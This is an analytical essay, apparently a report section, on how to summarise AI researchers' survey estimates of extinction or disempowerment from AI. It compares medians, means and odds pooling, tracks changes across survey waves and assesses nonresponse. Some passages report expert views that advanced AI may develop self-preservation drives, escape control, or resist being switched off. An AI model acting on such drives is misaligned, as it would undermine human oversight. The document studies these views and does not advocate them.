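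AI Impacts used this cluster of answers at 5% to address the worry that unconcerned researchers had dropped out of the survey partway through. In its worst case, the least concerned 5% of researchers left before the end, and the least concerned 5% of those who remained skipped the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. The true median for that question would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is also 5%.

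The direct question drew more high answers than the five-outcome question did. The published results describe the spread of those answers only by the distance between the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. That distance is 19 points for the any-cause version, 29 for loss of control and 19.9 for the 100-year version. Because people mostly answer in round numbers, the quartiles themselves are almost certainly the ones in this table.

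| Version, 2023 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 5% | 20% | 23 points |
| Loss of control | 1% | 10% | 30% | 26 points |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 5% | 20% | 22 points |

The values in the table cluster at round numbers, as the five-outcome answers do. AI Impacts also mentions that many respondents gave figures such as 10% or 50%. The lower quartile of 0.1% in the 100-year group suggests that at least a few people entered fractions of a percent.

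Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the public data to describe the 1,321 answers to the any-cause version. The answers range from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% range from 0% to 70%. So at least one researcher in twenty answered 0%, and about one in twenty answered 70% or more, which means answers near 100% are rare.

The right tail also explains why the any-cause version had a much higher mean than the "extremely bad" category in 2023, although both medians were 5%. About one respondent in ten put 25% or more on "extremely bad", while at least a quarter of the any-cause group answered 20% or more. Reporting only the medians would hide this difference.

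Answers to other questions about AI can also have a long right tail. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey's questions about dates, including one about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Asked for the probability of this within 20 years, researchers gave a median of 2% and a mean of 12.3%. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, which Adamczewski calls extreme polarisation. The extinction answers have no cluster near 100%, because so few of them exceed 70%. Most are low, and higher answers become steadily less common.

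### Why the mean is so far above the median

Ten invented answers reproduce the main features of the real ones:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 (in percent).

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The ten answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3%. Four of them are at least 10%. The real answers to the any-cause version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and 47% were at least 10%.

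The two highest answers, 40 and 80, contribute 120 of the 163 points, or about three-quarters of the mean, while the five lowest contribute 8 in total. The imbalance arises because probabilities cannot go below zero. The lowest answer is only 5 points below the median and the highest is 75 points above it, so the low answers in this group do not offset the high ones.

The mean depends mostly on how high the worried minority's answers are, so lowering the top answer would reduce the mean without changing the median. The median depends on the answers in the middle. If the two people who said 5% had said 2%, the median would fall to 2%, but the mean would fall only slightly, to 15.7%.

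The quartiles allow a rough version of the same calculation for the real any-cause answers. Nobody in the lowest quarter answered more than 1%, nobody in the next quarter more than 5%, and nobody in the third more than 20%. Together those three quarters can supply at most

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 6.5 points

of the 16.2-point mean. The remaining 9.7 points or more, at least 60% of the mean, come from the quarter of researchers with the highest answers. In the 2022 five-outcome question, the 9% who gave the worst outcome at least 50% supplied at least 4.5 points of a 14-point mean, or about a third.

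### Ways of combining the answers

Each method of turning many probabilities into one rests on an assumption about what the answers are worth.

The median depends only on the order of the answers, so it doesn't change if someone above the middle says 96% instead of 6%. It can be read as the result of a vote. If researchers voted on whether the risk is at least 5%, the median, at least half would agree, but less than half would agree to any higher figure (in the invented group, four out of ten). Using the median assumes that whether a person's answer is above or below a given figure is more trustworthy than how far it is from that figure.

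The mean gives every percentage point the same weight, whoever supplies it. Its justification comes from probability theory. Suppose that one of n researchers has the right probability, and that nobody can tell which. An outsider should then give each of them a 1/n chance of being the one to follow, and the outsider's own probability of catastrophe is

P(E) = (1/n) × p₁ + (1/n) × p₂ + … + (1/n) × pₙ,

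which is the mean. The assumption is that all the answers deserve equal credence, including those at the extremes.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The analyst sorts the answers, discards a fixed share at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one answer from each end of the invented group leaves a mean of 10.4%, and dropping two leaves 7.2%. Dropping four leaves only the two fives, so the trimmed mean equals the median. This method assumes that the most extreme answers are the least reliable, and the analyst still has to decide how many to drop. Although it removes the same number of answers from each end, trimming always lowers the mean of a group like this one, because the 80 contributes almost half of the total and the 0 contributes nothing. Grace and colleagues used trimmed means to test whether forecasts of dates had changed between 2022 and 2023, because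 a few enormous answers would otherwise have dominated the comparison, but they did not use them for extinction.

The geometric mean of odds works with ratios rather than differences. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The method multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

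pooled odds = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds).

Adamczewski explains the appeal of the geometric mean of odds with two pairs of forecasts: 1% and 10%, and 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary means are nearly the same, 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. It therefore gives as much weight to confident sceptics as to confident pessimists, which the ordinary mean does not. Another advantage is that if a discovery doubled every researcher's odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds would double too, whereas the odds implied by the ordinary mean might not.

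The method's drawback is that it takes extreme answers at face value. Adamczewski recommends it only to people willing to do that, because a forecaster who says 0.1% rather than 1% may have better evidence or may just be overconfident.

### What zeros do to the geometric mean

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, because the calculation multiplies the odds together and 0% has odds of zero. The pooled probability is then 0%, even if a thousand other researchers say 50%. A single answer of 100% makes it 100%, because its odds are infinite. If a group contains both answers, as the any-cause group does, the geometric mean is undefined. Adamczewski had the same problem with the questions about dates, where many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

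One remedy is to winsorize the data, which means replacing the most extreme values with less extreme ones. The analyst has to choose the replacement values. This table shows the results of several choices for the two zeros in the invented group, alongside results from the other methods.

| Method | Result for the ten answers |
|---|---|
| Mean | 16.3% |
| Trimmed mean, one answer dropped at each end | 10.4% |
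| Trimmed mean, two answers dropped at each end | 7.2% |
| Median | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros left in | 0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros replaced with 1% | 6.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros replaced with 0.1% | 4.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros replaced with 0.0001% | 1.1% |

Replacing the zeros with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% cuts the result by a factor of about four, even though the respondents' answers are the same. Making the replacement a thousand times smaller divides the pooled odds by 1,000 raised to the power of the share of zeros. With two zeros in ten answers, the divisor is 1,000^0.2, or about 4. In the 2022 five-outcome data, where a quarter of the answers were zero, it would be 1,000^0.25, or about 5.6. The survey doesn't show whether a person who typed 0 meant one in a thousand, one in a million or strictly impossible, so the data give no basis for choosing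 a replacement. Leaving out the zeros is no better, because it excludes the two people in the invented group who are least worried about AI and raises the result to 10.7%.

Adamczewski considers winsorizing too subjective for a headline figure but uses it to show how the ordinary mean works. For the questions about dates, the ordinary mean was close to the geometric mean of odds after winsorizing, which here raised every answer below 10% to 10% and lowered every answer above 90% to 90%. In the invented group, the same method gives 17.1%, close to the ordinary mean of 16.3%. Differences among low answers barely affect the ordinary mean, and more than half of the researchers' answers were low.

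### Median or mean

Calculating a geometric mean of the extinction answers requires guessing a nonzero value to replace the zeros, so the practical choice is between the median and the mean. For the any-cause version of the question, the median and mean differ by a factor of three.

Careless answers affect the median less than the mean. The survey team had no way to catch a researcher who typed 90 instead of 9, or who gave the probability of a good future by mistake. If 5% of respondents had typed random numbers between 0 and 100, they would have contributed about 2.5 points to the mean, but a median in the middle of a large cluster of answers would probably not have moved.

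Careless answers also tend to err in one direction. If the right probability of catastrophe is 2%, a researcher can overshoot it by as much as 98 points but undershoot it by at most 2, so large mistakes can only push the mean up. The median would rise only if more people overshot than undershot. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate, but this depends on high and low errors partly cancelling, as they do when people guess a weight or a distance. Neither the mean nor the median corrects an error that most researchers share, for instance because they have all read the same few arguments.

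The mean takes account of outlying answers from people who may know something the others don't. Suppose nine researchers who have never looked into the matter say 2%, and a tenth, who has found a serious flaw in every known method of controlling advanced AI, says 60%. The median is 2%, as it would have been without the discovery, but the mean is 7.8%. Informed optimists move the mean far less than informed pessimists do. If nine people say 10% and a tenth says 0% because she has found a method of control that works, the mean only drops to 9%.

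The mean is also better suited to decisions. The expected harm from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A government that calculated this harm from each researcher's probability and averaged the results would get the same figure as if it had used the mean probability. This is not generally true of the median. Means also add up correctly across the five outcomes, which medians do not.

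A single extreme answer distorts the mean less for probabilities than for most other quantities. No answer can exceed 100%, so one person can shift the mean of 1,321 answers by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Answers given in years have no upper limit. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, respondents gave a median of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000, as Adamczewski shows. The mean is absurdly high because Grace and colleagues had recorded "never" and "infinity" as 100 million years.

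Whether the mean or the median is better depends on why some researchers gave very high answers. If those answers mostly come from mistakes, alarm or a dislike of thinking in small numbers, the median is closer to what a careful group would say. If they come from people who have understood a danger that others have overlooked, the median discards the most useful part of the data. The distribution alone can't show which explanation is right, because a researcher could give the same number by mistake or for a good reason.

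AI Impacts uses the median for its headline figure on extinction or disempowerment, but the mean for its headline HLMI date. It gets that date by fitting a curve to each person's forecasts and averaging the curves. If it had also used the mean for extinction or disempowerment, the headline figure would have been between 14% and 19%, depending on the question's wording, rather than 5% or 10%. One can defend the difference, since the team publishes both averages for extinction and the median is the more cautious choice for a claim that critics will examine closely. For dates, Adamczewski prefers the median, mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines years or probabilities. He rates his confidence that using the median is an improvement as "very low".

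### Disagreement behind a 5% median

Machine learning researchers have never deliberated together to agree on a forecast, as a committee does, so calling any of these figures "the field's probability" wrongly suggests a joint belief. Each figure also depends on the method used to summarize the answers. The same answers from the ten invented people give 16.3%, 5% or 1.1%, and all three are calculated correctly.

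Researchers can also have a median answer of 5% without agreeing on 5%. Ten answers have a median of 5% if all ten are 5%, but also if four are 0%, two are 5% and four are 90%. In the second case, the group disagrees so deeply that at least four members are badly wrong. The actual researchers are between these two cases, with about one in five near 5% and the rest spread widely on both sides.

AI Impacts infers from the variety of answers that individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group's combined judgment might still be good. On the any-cause version of the question, a quarter of the answers are 1% or lower and a quarter are 20% or higher, so at least a quarter of the researchers must be off by a factor of more than four. If the right figure is below about 4.5%, everyone in the top quarter is too high by that much, and if it is above 4.5%, everyone in the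 bottom quarter is too low by that much.

Differences in wording cannot explain this spread, because everyone in the any-cause group read the same sentence. Some of the spread may be inconsistency, since the same person might have answered 5% one day and 10% the next. That could explain the gap between neighbouring round numbers, but hardly the gap between 1% and 70%.

Reports of survey results sometimes give a margin of error, which can make researchers seem to agree more closely than they do. For the any-cause mean, the standard error is 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 points, which puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 15% to 17.4%. That interval describes how precisely the survey measured the average. A larger sample would narrow it but would leave the range of the middle 90% of individual answers, from 0% to 70%, about as wide. Adamczewski worries that casual readers of the earlier ESPAI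 charts mistook the narrow band around the average forecast for the range of expert opinion.

Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, give answers that are much closer together than the researchers'. In November 2026 Kauk put the any-cause question to 241 of these models. Their median was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, compared with 23 for the researchers. With so little spread, the choice of average hardly matters, and "about 10%" describes most of the group. Kauk does not treat the agreement as independent evidence about the risk, because the models were probably trained on published expert polls. He warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

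Adamczewski's most confident recommendation for reporting surveys is to give the range of the middle half of the answers alongside whichever average the writer prefers. For the any-cause version in 2023, a report would give a median of 5%, a middle half from 1% to 20%, and a mean of 16%, most of which comes from the highest quarter of the answers.

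## How the answers moved from 2016 to 2026

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The mean was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. Researchers also gave less probability to "extremely good" outcomes over this period. The newest of these answers date from October 2023, before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

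### The repeated questions

Only the five-outcome question has been asked since 2016. The table's 2016 and 2022 figures come from AI Impacts' account of the 2022 wave, and its 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' account of the 2023 wave.

| Outcome | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% | 20% | 25% |
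| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

For 2016, Grace and colleagues give medians of 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad".

Researchers became more pessimistic on average between 2016 and 2022. The combined mean probability of the two good outcomes fell from 57% to 50%, and that of the two bad outcomes rose from 23% to 31%, mostly because the worst category rose by five points. In 2023 the worst category fell by the same five points, most of which went to "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" rather than "extremely good". Compared with 2016, the 2023 mean was four points lower for "extremely good", four points higher for "on balance bad", and within a point of its 2016 value for the other three outcomes.

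Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome halved from 20% to 10%, while the mean fell by only three points. The median probably fell more because answers cluster at round numbers.

The 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, conducted between the first two waves, covered authors at the same two conferences. AI Impacts advises against treating much of its data as part of the series, because Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions and the definition of HLMI. Taken at face value, the survey's median of 2% for "extremely bad" would mean that worry fell after 2016 and then more than doubled by 2022.

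From 2022 to 2023, the median answer to the direct question stayed at 5% for the any-cause version and 10% for the loss-of-control version. The 2022 groups were too small to show much about changes in the means. If their answers were as widely spread as those in 2023, chance alone could move either mean by about four points between the two surveys, so only a large change would be distinguishable from chance.

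AI Impacts has reported eight medians for outcomes this severe across the three waves and both questions. Six are 5% and two are 10%.

### Movement beneath a steady median

A median at a popular round number can stay there even when many of the answers around it change. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%, which AI Impacts called the most notable difference between the two waves. That was at most about ten people in 2016 and about fifty in 2022.

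If those extra six respondents in every hundred would otherwise have answered around 5%, they raised the mean by at least 0.06 × 45, or 2.7 points, which is more than half of its five-point rise. The median stayed at 5% because enough respondents still gave that answer.

The next change was in the opposite direction and nearer the middle. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. With 559 answers in the first of those waves and 2,704 in the second, the standard error of the difference is

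√(0.48 × 0.52/559 + 0.38 × 0.62/2,704) ≈ 2.3 percentage points,

so the fall is more than four standard errors and sampling luck is a very poor explanation for it.

In 2022, about 268 of the 559 respondents gave 10% or more. If a dozen others had done so too, the median would have been 10% instead of 5%. In 2023, it would have taken about 330 more of the 2,704 respondents to raise the median to 10%. The headline that year was that researchers' estimate of the risk had not changed. If AI Impacts had happened to reach a dozen slightly more worried researchers in 2022, the headline would have been that the estimate had halved, even though the answers would have been nearly the same.

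The reason the share fell is less clear. Researchers may have become less worried about the worst outcome. That would be surprising in a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters about AI's dangers, but the subject's new prominence may have led some people to reconsider it more calmly.

Changes in the survey itself may have contributed to the fall between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 73% of the people who started the survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. The five-outcome question got answers from 559 of 738 respondents in 2022 and from 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If all 179 people who didn't answer it in 2022 would have answered below 10%, the share at 10% or more would have been 36%, slightly lower than in 2023. That assumption is extreme, since people leave questionnaires for many reasons besides disagreeing with them, but a milder version could explain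 part of the fall.

AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023. Half of the respondents rated the list of worrying scenarios first, and thinking about milder harms might have led them to move some probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad".

Other answers suggest that researchers did not become less concerned overall. In all three waves, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise research aimed at reducing AI's risks, relative to its current priority. The share answering "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Most of the growth was in "much more", which rose from 14% to 33% and then 34%. Respondents were comparing with the priority at the time, and the field of AI safety grew over those years, so the same answer called for more research in absolute terms in 2023 than in 2016. The largest shift in these attitudes came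 while the median probability of catastrophe did not change. A researcher could keep the same estimate of 5% and still come to think the risk deserves more work.

### Different people in each wave

AI Impacts draws a new sample of recently published researchers for each wave, a design called a repeated cross-section. It can't show which researchers changed their minds, as a panel that surveyed the same people each time could.

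In a repeated cross-section, the average can change even if nobody's opinion does. Many authors at the 2022 conferences had not published anything by 2016, and some of the 2016 respondents have since left research. If the newcomers were more worried than the people they replaced, the mean would rise. A change in where respondents studied would also move the forecast dates for HLMI, because in all three waves, those who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected it significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

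The design works well for measuring what the field currently thinks, since a panel recruited in 2016 would now leave out everyone who entered later. It is less useful for finding out whether events such as the release of ChatGPT changed anyone's mind. AI Impacts organised a panel alongside the 2022 wave, contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the one by Zhang and colleagues and giving them the questions they had answered before. However, the comparisons in Grace and colleagues' article use the full cross-sections.

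Turnover matters less between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were 14 months apart, but AI Impacts also expanded from two venues to six, which could have brought in researchers with different views. To check this, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences. These respondents' opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

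The new venues do not explain the fall. If NeurIPS and ICML authors had still given the worst outcome 14% on average, the other 42% of respondents would have had to average about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. Similarly, if 48% of NeurIPS and ICML authors had still given that outcome a probability of 10% or more, the share among the other respondents would have had to be about 24%. Gaps that large would have been obvious in the check.

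### A closer date without a higher probability

Researchers' forecasts of when HLMI will be feasible changed far more than their median probability of catastrophe. The table also includes a similar question about when machines could take over every occupation, which Grace and colleagues call full automation of labour.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
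| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years between the first two waves, then came 13 years closer in the next 14 months. Grace's first report on the 2022 wave gave that wave's date as 2059, so the exact size of the second change depends on rounding. The change does not depend on how AI Impacts asked the question. People give later dates when asked for the probability of HLMI by a fixed year than when asked for the year by which it reaches a fixed probability, but even the first group's 2023 forecast was 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. Forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, came only one year closer on average, and 11 of the 32 that AI Impacts asked about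 in both 2022 and 2023 moved further away.

Expecting HLMI sooner gives respondents little reason to raise their probability of catastrophe on the five-outcome question, because they answer it assuming that HLMI "will at some point exist". Someone who moves their date for HLMI from 2060 to 2047, but keeps the same view of what it would do to the world, should give the same five numbers.

The any-cause version does not make that assumption, but it has no deadline either. So expecting HLMI sooner would raise a respondent's answer only if it also made them more confident that HLMI will ever be built, or changed their view of its effects.

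The 100-year version is different, because the sooner researchers expect HLMI, the more of its risk falls within the 100 years. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe soon after it arrived, and ignores the risk from weaker AI. If their estimate of the chance that HLMI arrives within 100 years rises from 60% to 80%, their answer should rise from 6% to 8%. We can't tell whether this happened, because the published results for that version cover only one wave.

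The date could still affect the risk. Many people who worry about AI argue that an early arrival leaves less time to learn how to control such systems. But researchers disagree about whether faster is worse. In 2023, slightly more of them said they would be most optimistic with faster progress over the next five years than with slower progress. If HLMI seeming closer led some respondents to raise their probability of catastrophe and others to lower it, the average could stay the same.

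Researchers' expectations of what would follow HLMI were also stable. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress, for example tenfold. In all three waves, the median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. The surveys also described an argument that AI doing nearly all research and development would set off a feedback loop and make progress more than ten times faster within five years. The share of respondents who gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct was 51% in 2016, 54% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. These stable expectations fit with a steady probability of catastrophe, even though researchers expected HLMI sooner by 2023.

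Part of the contrast arises because the headline date is based on a mean, while the headline risk is a median. Comparing the date with the mean risk is fairer, but the mean for the worst outcome fell between 2022 and 2023, which makes a simple link between earlier dates and higher risk look even less likely.

### Evidence since October 2023

In July 2025 a forum user asked for more recent surveys with results like those of 2023 (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), and Grace replied that the results of the 2024 wave should be out soon. In October 2025 AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon". A search in early December 2026 found no published answers from that wave to either question about extinction-level outcomes. When they appear, they could give the 100-year version its first comparison, though they would already be about two years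 old.

The latest comparable probability is therefore from October 2023, three years and two months ago. That is almost three times as long as it took the forecast HLMI date to move by 13 years. The 2023 forecast also included a 10% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2027, which is next year.

AI has changed a great deal in that time, and Grace and colleagues give an example of how quickly descriptions of it go out of date. In April 2024 the AI Index, an annual report on progress in the field, listed competition-level mathematics as an area where AI trailed humans. Three months later Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

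AI Impacts thanks the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer by name as a participant in the 2022 survey. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), Conitzer writes that the idea of AI systems designing better AI systems, which then design better ones still, had always been abstract and futuristic "until recently". He now considers it plausible because of what frontier AI can do in programming, mathematics and research, and because it can work coherently over long periods. He adds that AI companies are starting to pursue it. AI Impacts had described a similar feedback loop to its respondents as a hypothetical consequence of HLMI.

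People inside those companies have made similar statements. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they asked the US government to support work on ways to pace development. Because the signatories chose to sign, we can't tell from their number what share of staff hold this concern, and none of them had to estimate the risk's probability.

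The newest survey evidence is about policy. On 7 November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The article's summary doesn't include the organiser, the number of respondents or any probability of catastrophe, so the result cannot extend the series that began in 2016.

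The closest earlier figure is from 2023, when 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. This is not directly comparable with the later figure of more than half, because the 2023 question offered five speeds and no option to stop, and it asked about optimism rather than what anyone should do. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of researcher. An increase from 35% to more than half would be large and would fit with what has happened in AI since, but even a real increase would not establish how likely researchers think extinction or disempowerment is. A researcher can want a slower pace because of jobs, cyberattacks or misinformation and still put the risk at 5%.

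## Which researchers give higher numbers, and whether those who did not answer matter

In 2023, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction or disempowerment from AI a median probability of 9%. Those who had thought little about the subject gave 5%, the same as respondents overall. The table shows the medians that Grace and colleagues report for several groups, combining the three versions of the direct question.

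| Group | Extinction or disempowerment | "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject | 9% | 5% |
| Had thought "a little" or "very little" about it | 5% | 5% |
| First degree in Asia | 10% | 5% |
| First degree in North America | 5% | 5% |
| First degree in Europe | 5% | Not reported |
| Works in industry | 5% | 5% |
| Works in academia | 5% | 5% |

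### Prior thought

AI Impacts gave an example for each level of prior thought. "Very little" meant something like "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little" meant the subject had come up in conversation a few times. "A lot" meant having thought enough to have one's own views, and "a great deal" meant having a particular interest in the subject.

Because answers cluster at round numbers, a median of 9% suggests that about half of the more thoughtful group answered 10% or more. The gap between 9% and 5% may therefore exaggerate how much the two groups' views differ.

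Another table in the same article shows a much larger gap: 71% of the researchers who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These shares can't be right if the other figures are. A group in which 71% answered above 10% would have a median above 10%, but Grace and colleagues put that group's median at 5%. The two shares would also amount to about 1,000 people, nearly everyone in the survey who answered 10% or more, leaving almost none among the roughly 970 respondents in neither group. The medians are the safer evidence, and they show a small difference on one question and none on the other.

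Researchers may become more worried as they learn more about the subject. But people who are already worried have a reason to think about it more, and Grace and colleagues warn that this selection effect could produce the same pattern.

### Region, gender and career

Researchers with a first degree from Asia gave the highest median on the direct question, but on the five-outcome question they were more hopeful than researchers educated in North America. Their medians were 15% for "extremely good" and 10% for "on balance bad", while the North American group gave 10% and 15%. Their higher number on the direct question may partly reflect rounding. They also expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, which would raise their answers to the version with a 100-year limit.

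Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, than men. Grace and colleagues don't publish a separate median for women, who made up only about one in ten of the researchers they checked.

Seniority made little difference by most measures. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 or more citations and 56% of those with 10,000 or more. Time in the field mattered more, according to AI Impacts. The share was 54% among those with at least five years in their current field, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty, so the median for that last group must be below 5%. The group was probably small, because the article's forecasts of high-level machine intelligence by time in field cover only 208 researchers.

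### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked more closely at the link between knowledge of AI safety and concern about it. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the people emailed were NeurIPS authors. Field added around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in a Cambridge AI safety fellowship. The fellowship participants made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

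Field reports no probabilities of catastrophe, despite the paper's title. The 111 participants rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements that Field took from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts. They also said how soon they thought anyone should build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

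Field found two clusters of opinion. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that claims of catastrophic risk are overstated. They also wanted general AI sooner. Those who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to agree that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

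These are clusters of beliefs rather than people, and many participants held beliefs from both. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Field linked two beliefs when the correlation between them was at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, since one answer then accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

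Experts who were more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned. One such concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running, because these help with almost any goal. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The better experts knew the term, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23).

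Another term was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among participants who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The first group had only about 26 people, so 15% is about four of them.

A few safety researchers may account for much of the pattern. Every average Field gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably seven. They averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5 when asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, that gap alone could produce more than half of the −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference among other researchers.

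Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That is possible, but worry could also lead people to read the literature, while unworried people see no reason to. A third factor could also produce both, as when someone takes a job in AI safety and picks up the vocabulary and the concern from the same colleagues. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that some of their worry comes from not knowing how the technology works.

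An experiment within the survey could have helped settle the direction of causation. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages and compared their agreement with the statements before and after reading it. Three passages warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data were too weak to establish an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and one short passage is a poor substitute for years of familiarity with a field. The result counts against the idea that a single good argument persuades sceptics, but it leaves open whether longer study would.

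Field also acknowledges that experts who were already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. The same worry applies to the much larger AI Impacts survey, where 85% of the people invited did not take part.

### The researchers who did not answer

A low response rate biases a survey only if people's opinions, or something connected with them, affect whether they answer. Most people who did not answer the 2023 survey never saw a question. Of the 18,459 people AI Impacts could reach, 3,270 opened the survey and 2,778 answered something. Only 492 of the 15,681 non-respondents, or 3%, had opened it. Those 492 could see no more than the first three pages without answering, and only the third page mentioned extinction. The decision not to take part therefore depended almost entirely on the invitation.

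The invitation was vaguely worded, but it included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier waves, so a curious or well-informed researcher could have guessed that risk would come up. In 2022 AI Impacts tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI. All got response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. This is only modestly reassuring, because the test was not a careful experiment, and a logo that attracted worried researchers and put off sceptical ones could leave the overall response rate unchanged.

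AI Impacts also points out that few people left partway through. If many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, others would probably have quit when those questions appeared. The argument has some force, but people who have spent ten minutes on a questionnaire and will receive $50 for it have a reason to finish that someone reading an invitation doesn't.

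The evidence is stronger against the suspicion that people worried about AI risk flooded the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Suppose that all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and remove them. The share of the remaining respondents who did so is

(57.8 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) ≈ 53%,

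so the median would not fall below 5%. The median of 5% among researchers who had given the subject little or no thought points the same way. Someone who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines is unlikely to have joined a survey in order to raise the alarm about them.

Neither check helps with the opposite problem of sceptics who chose not to take part. AI Impacts knows of a few, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused because he objected to the slant of the questions. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Of the 12 who used it, two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI progress. AI Impacts guesses from this that people's opinions might explain about 10% of refusals, though it considers even that unlikely.

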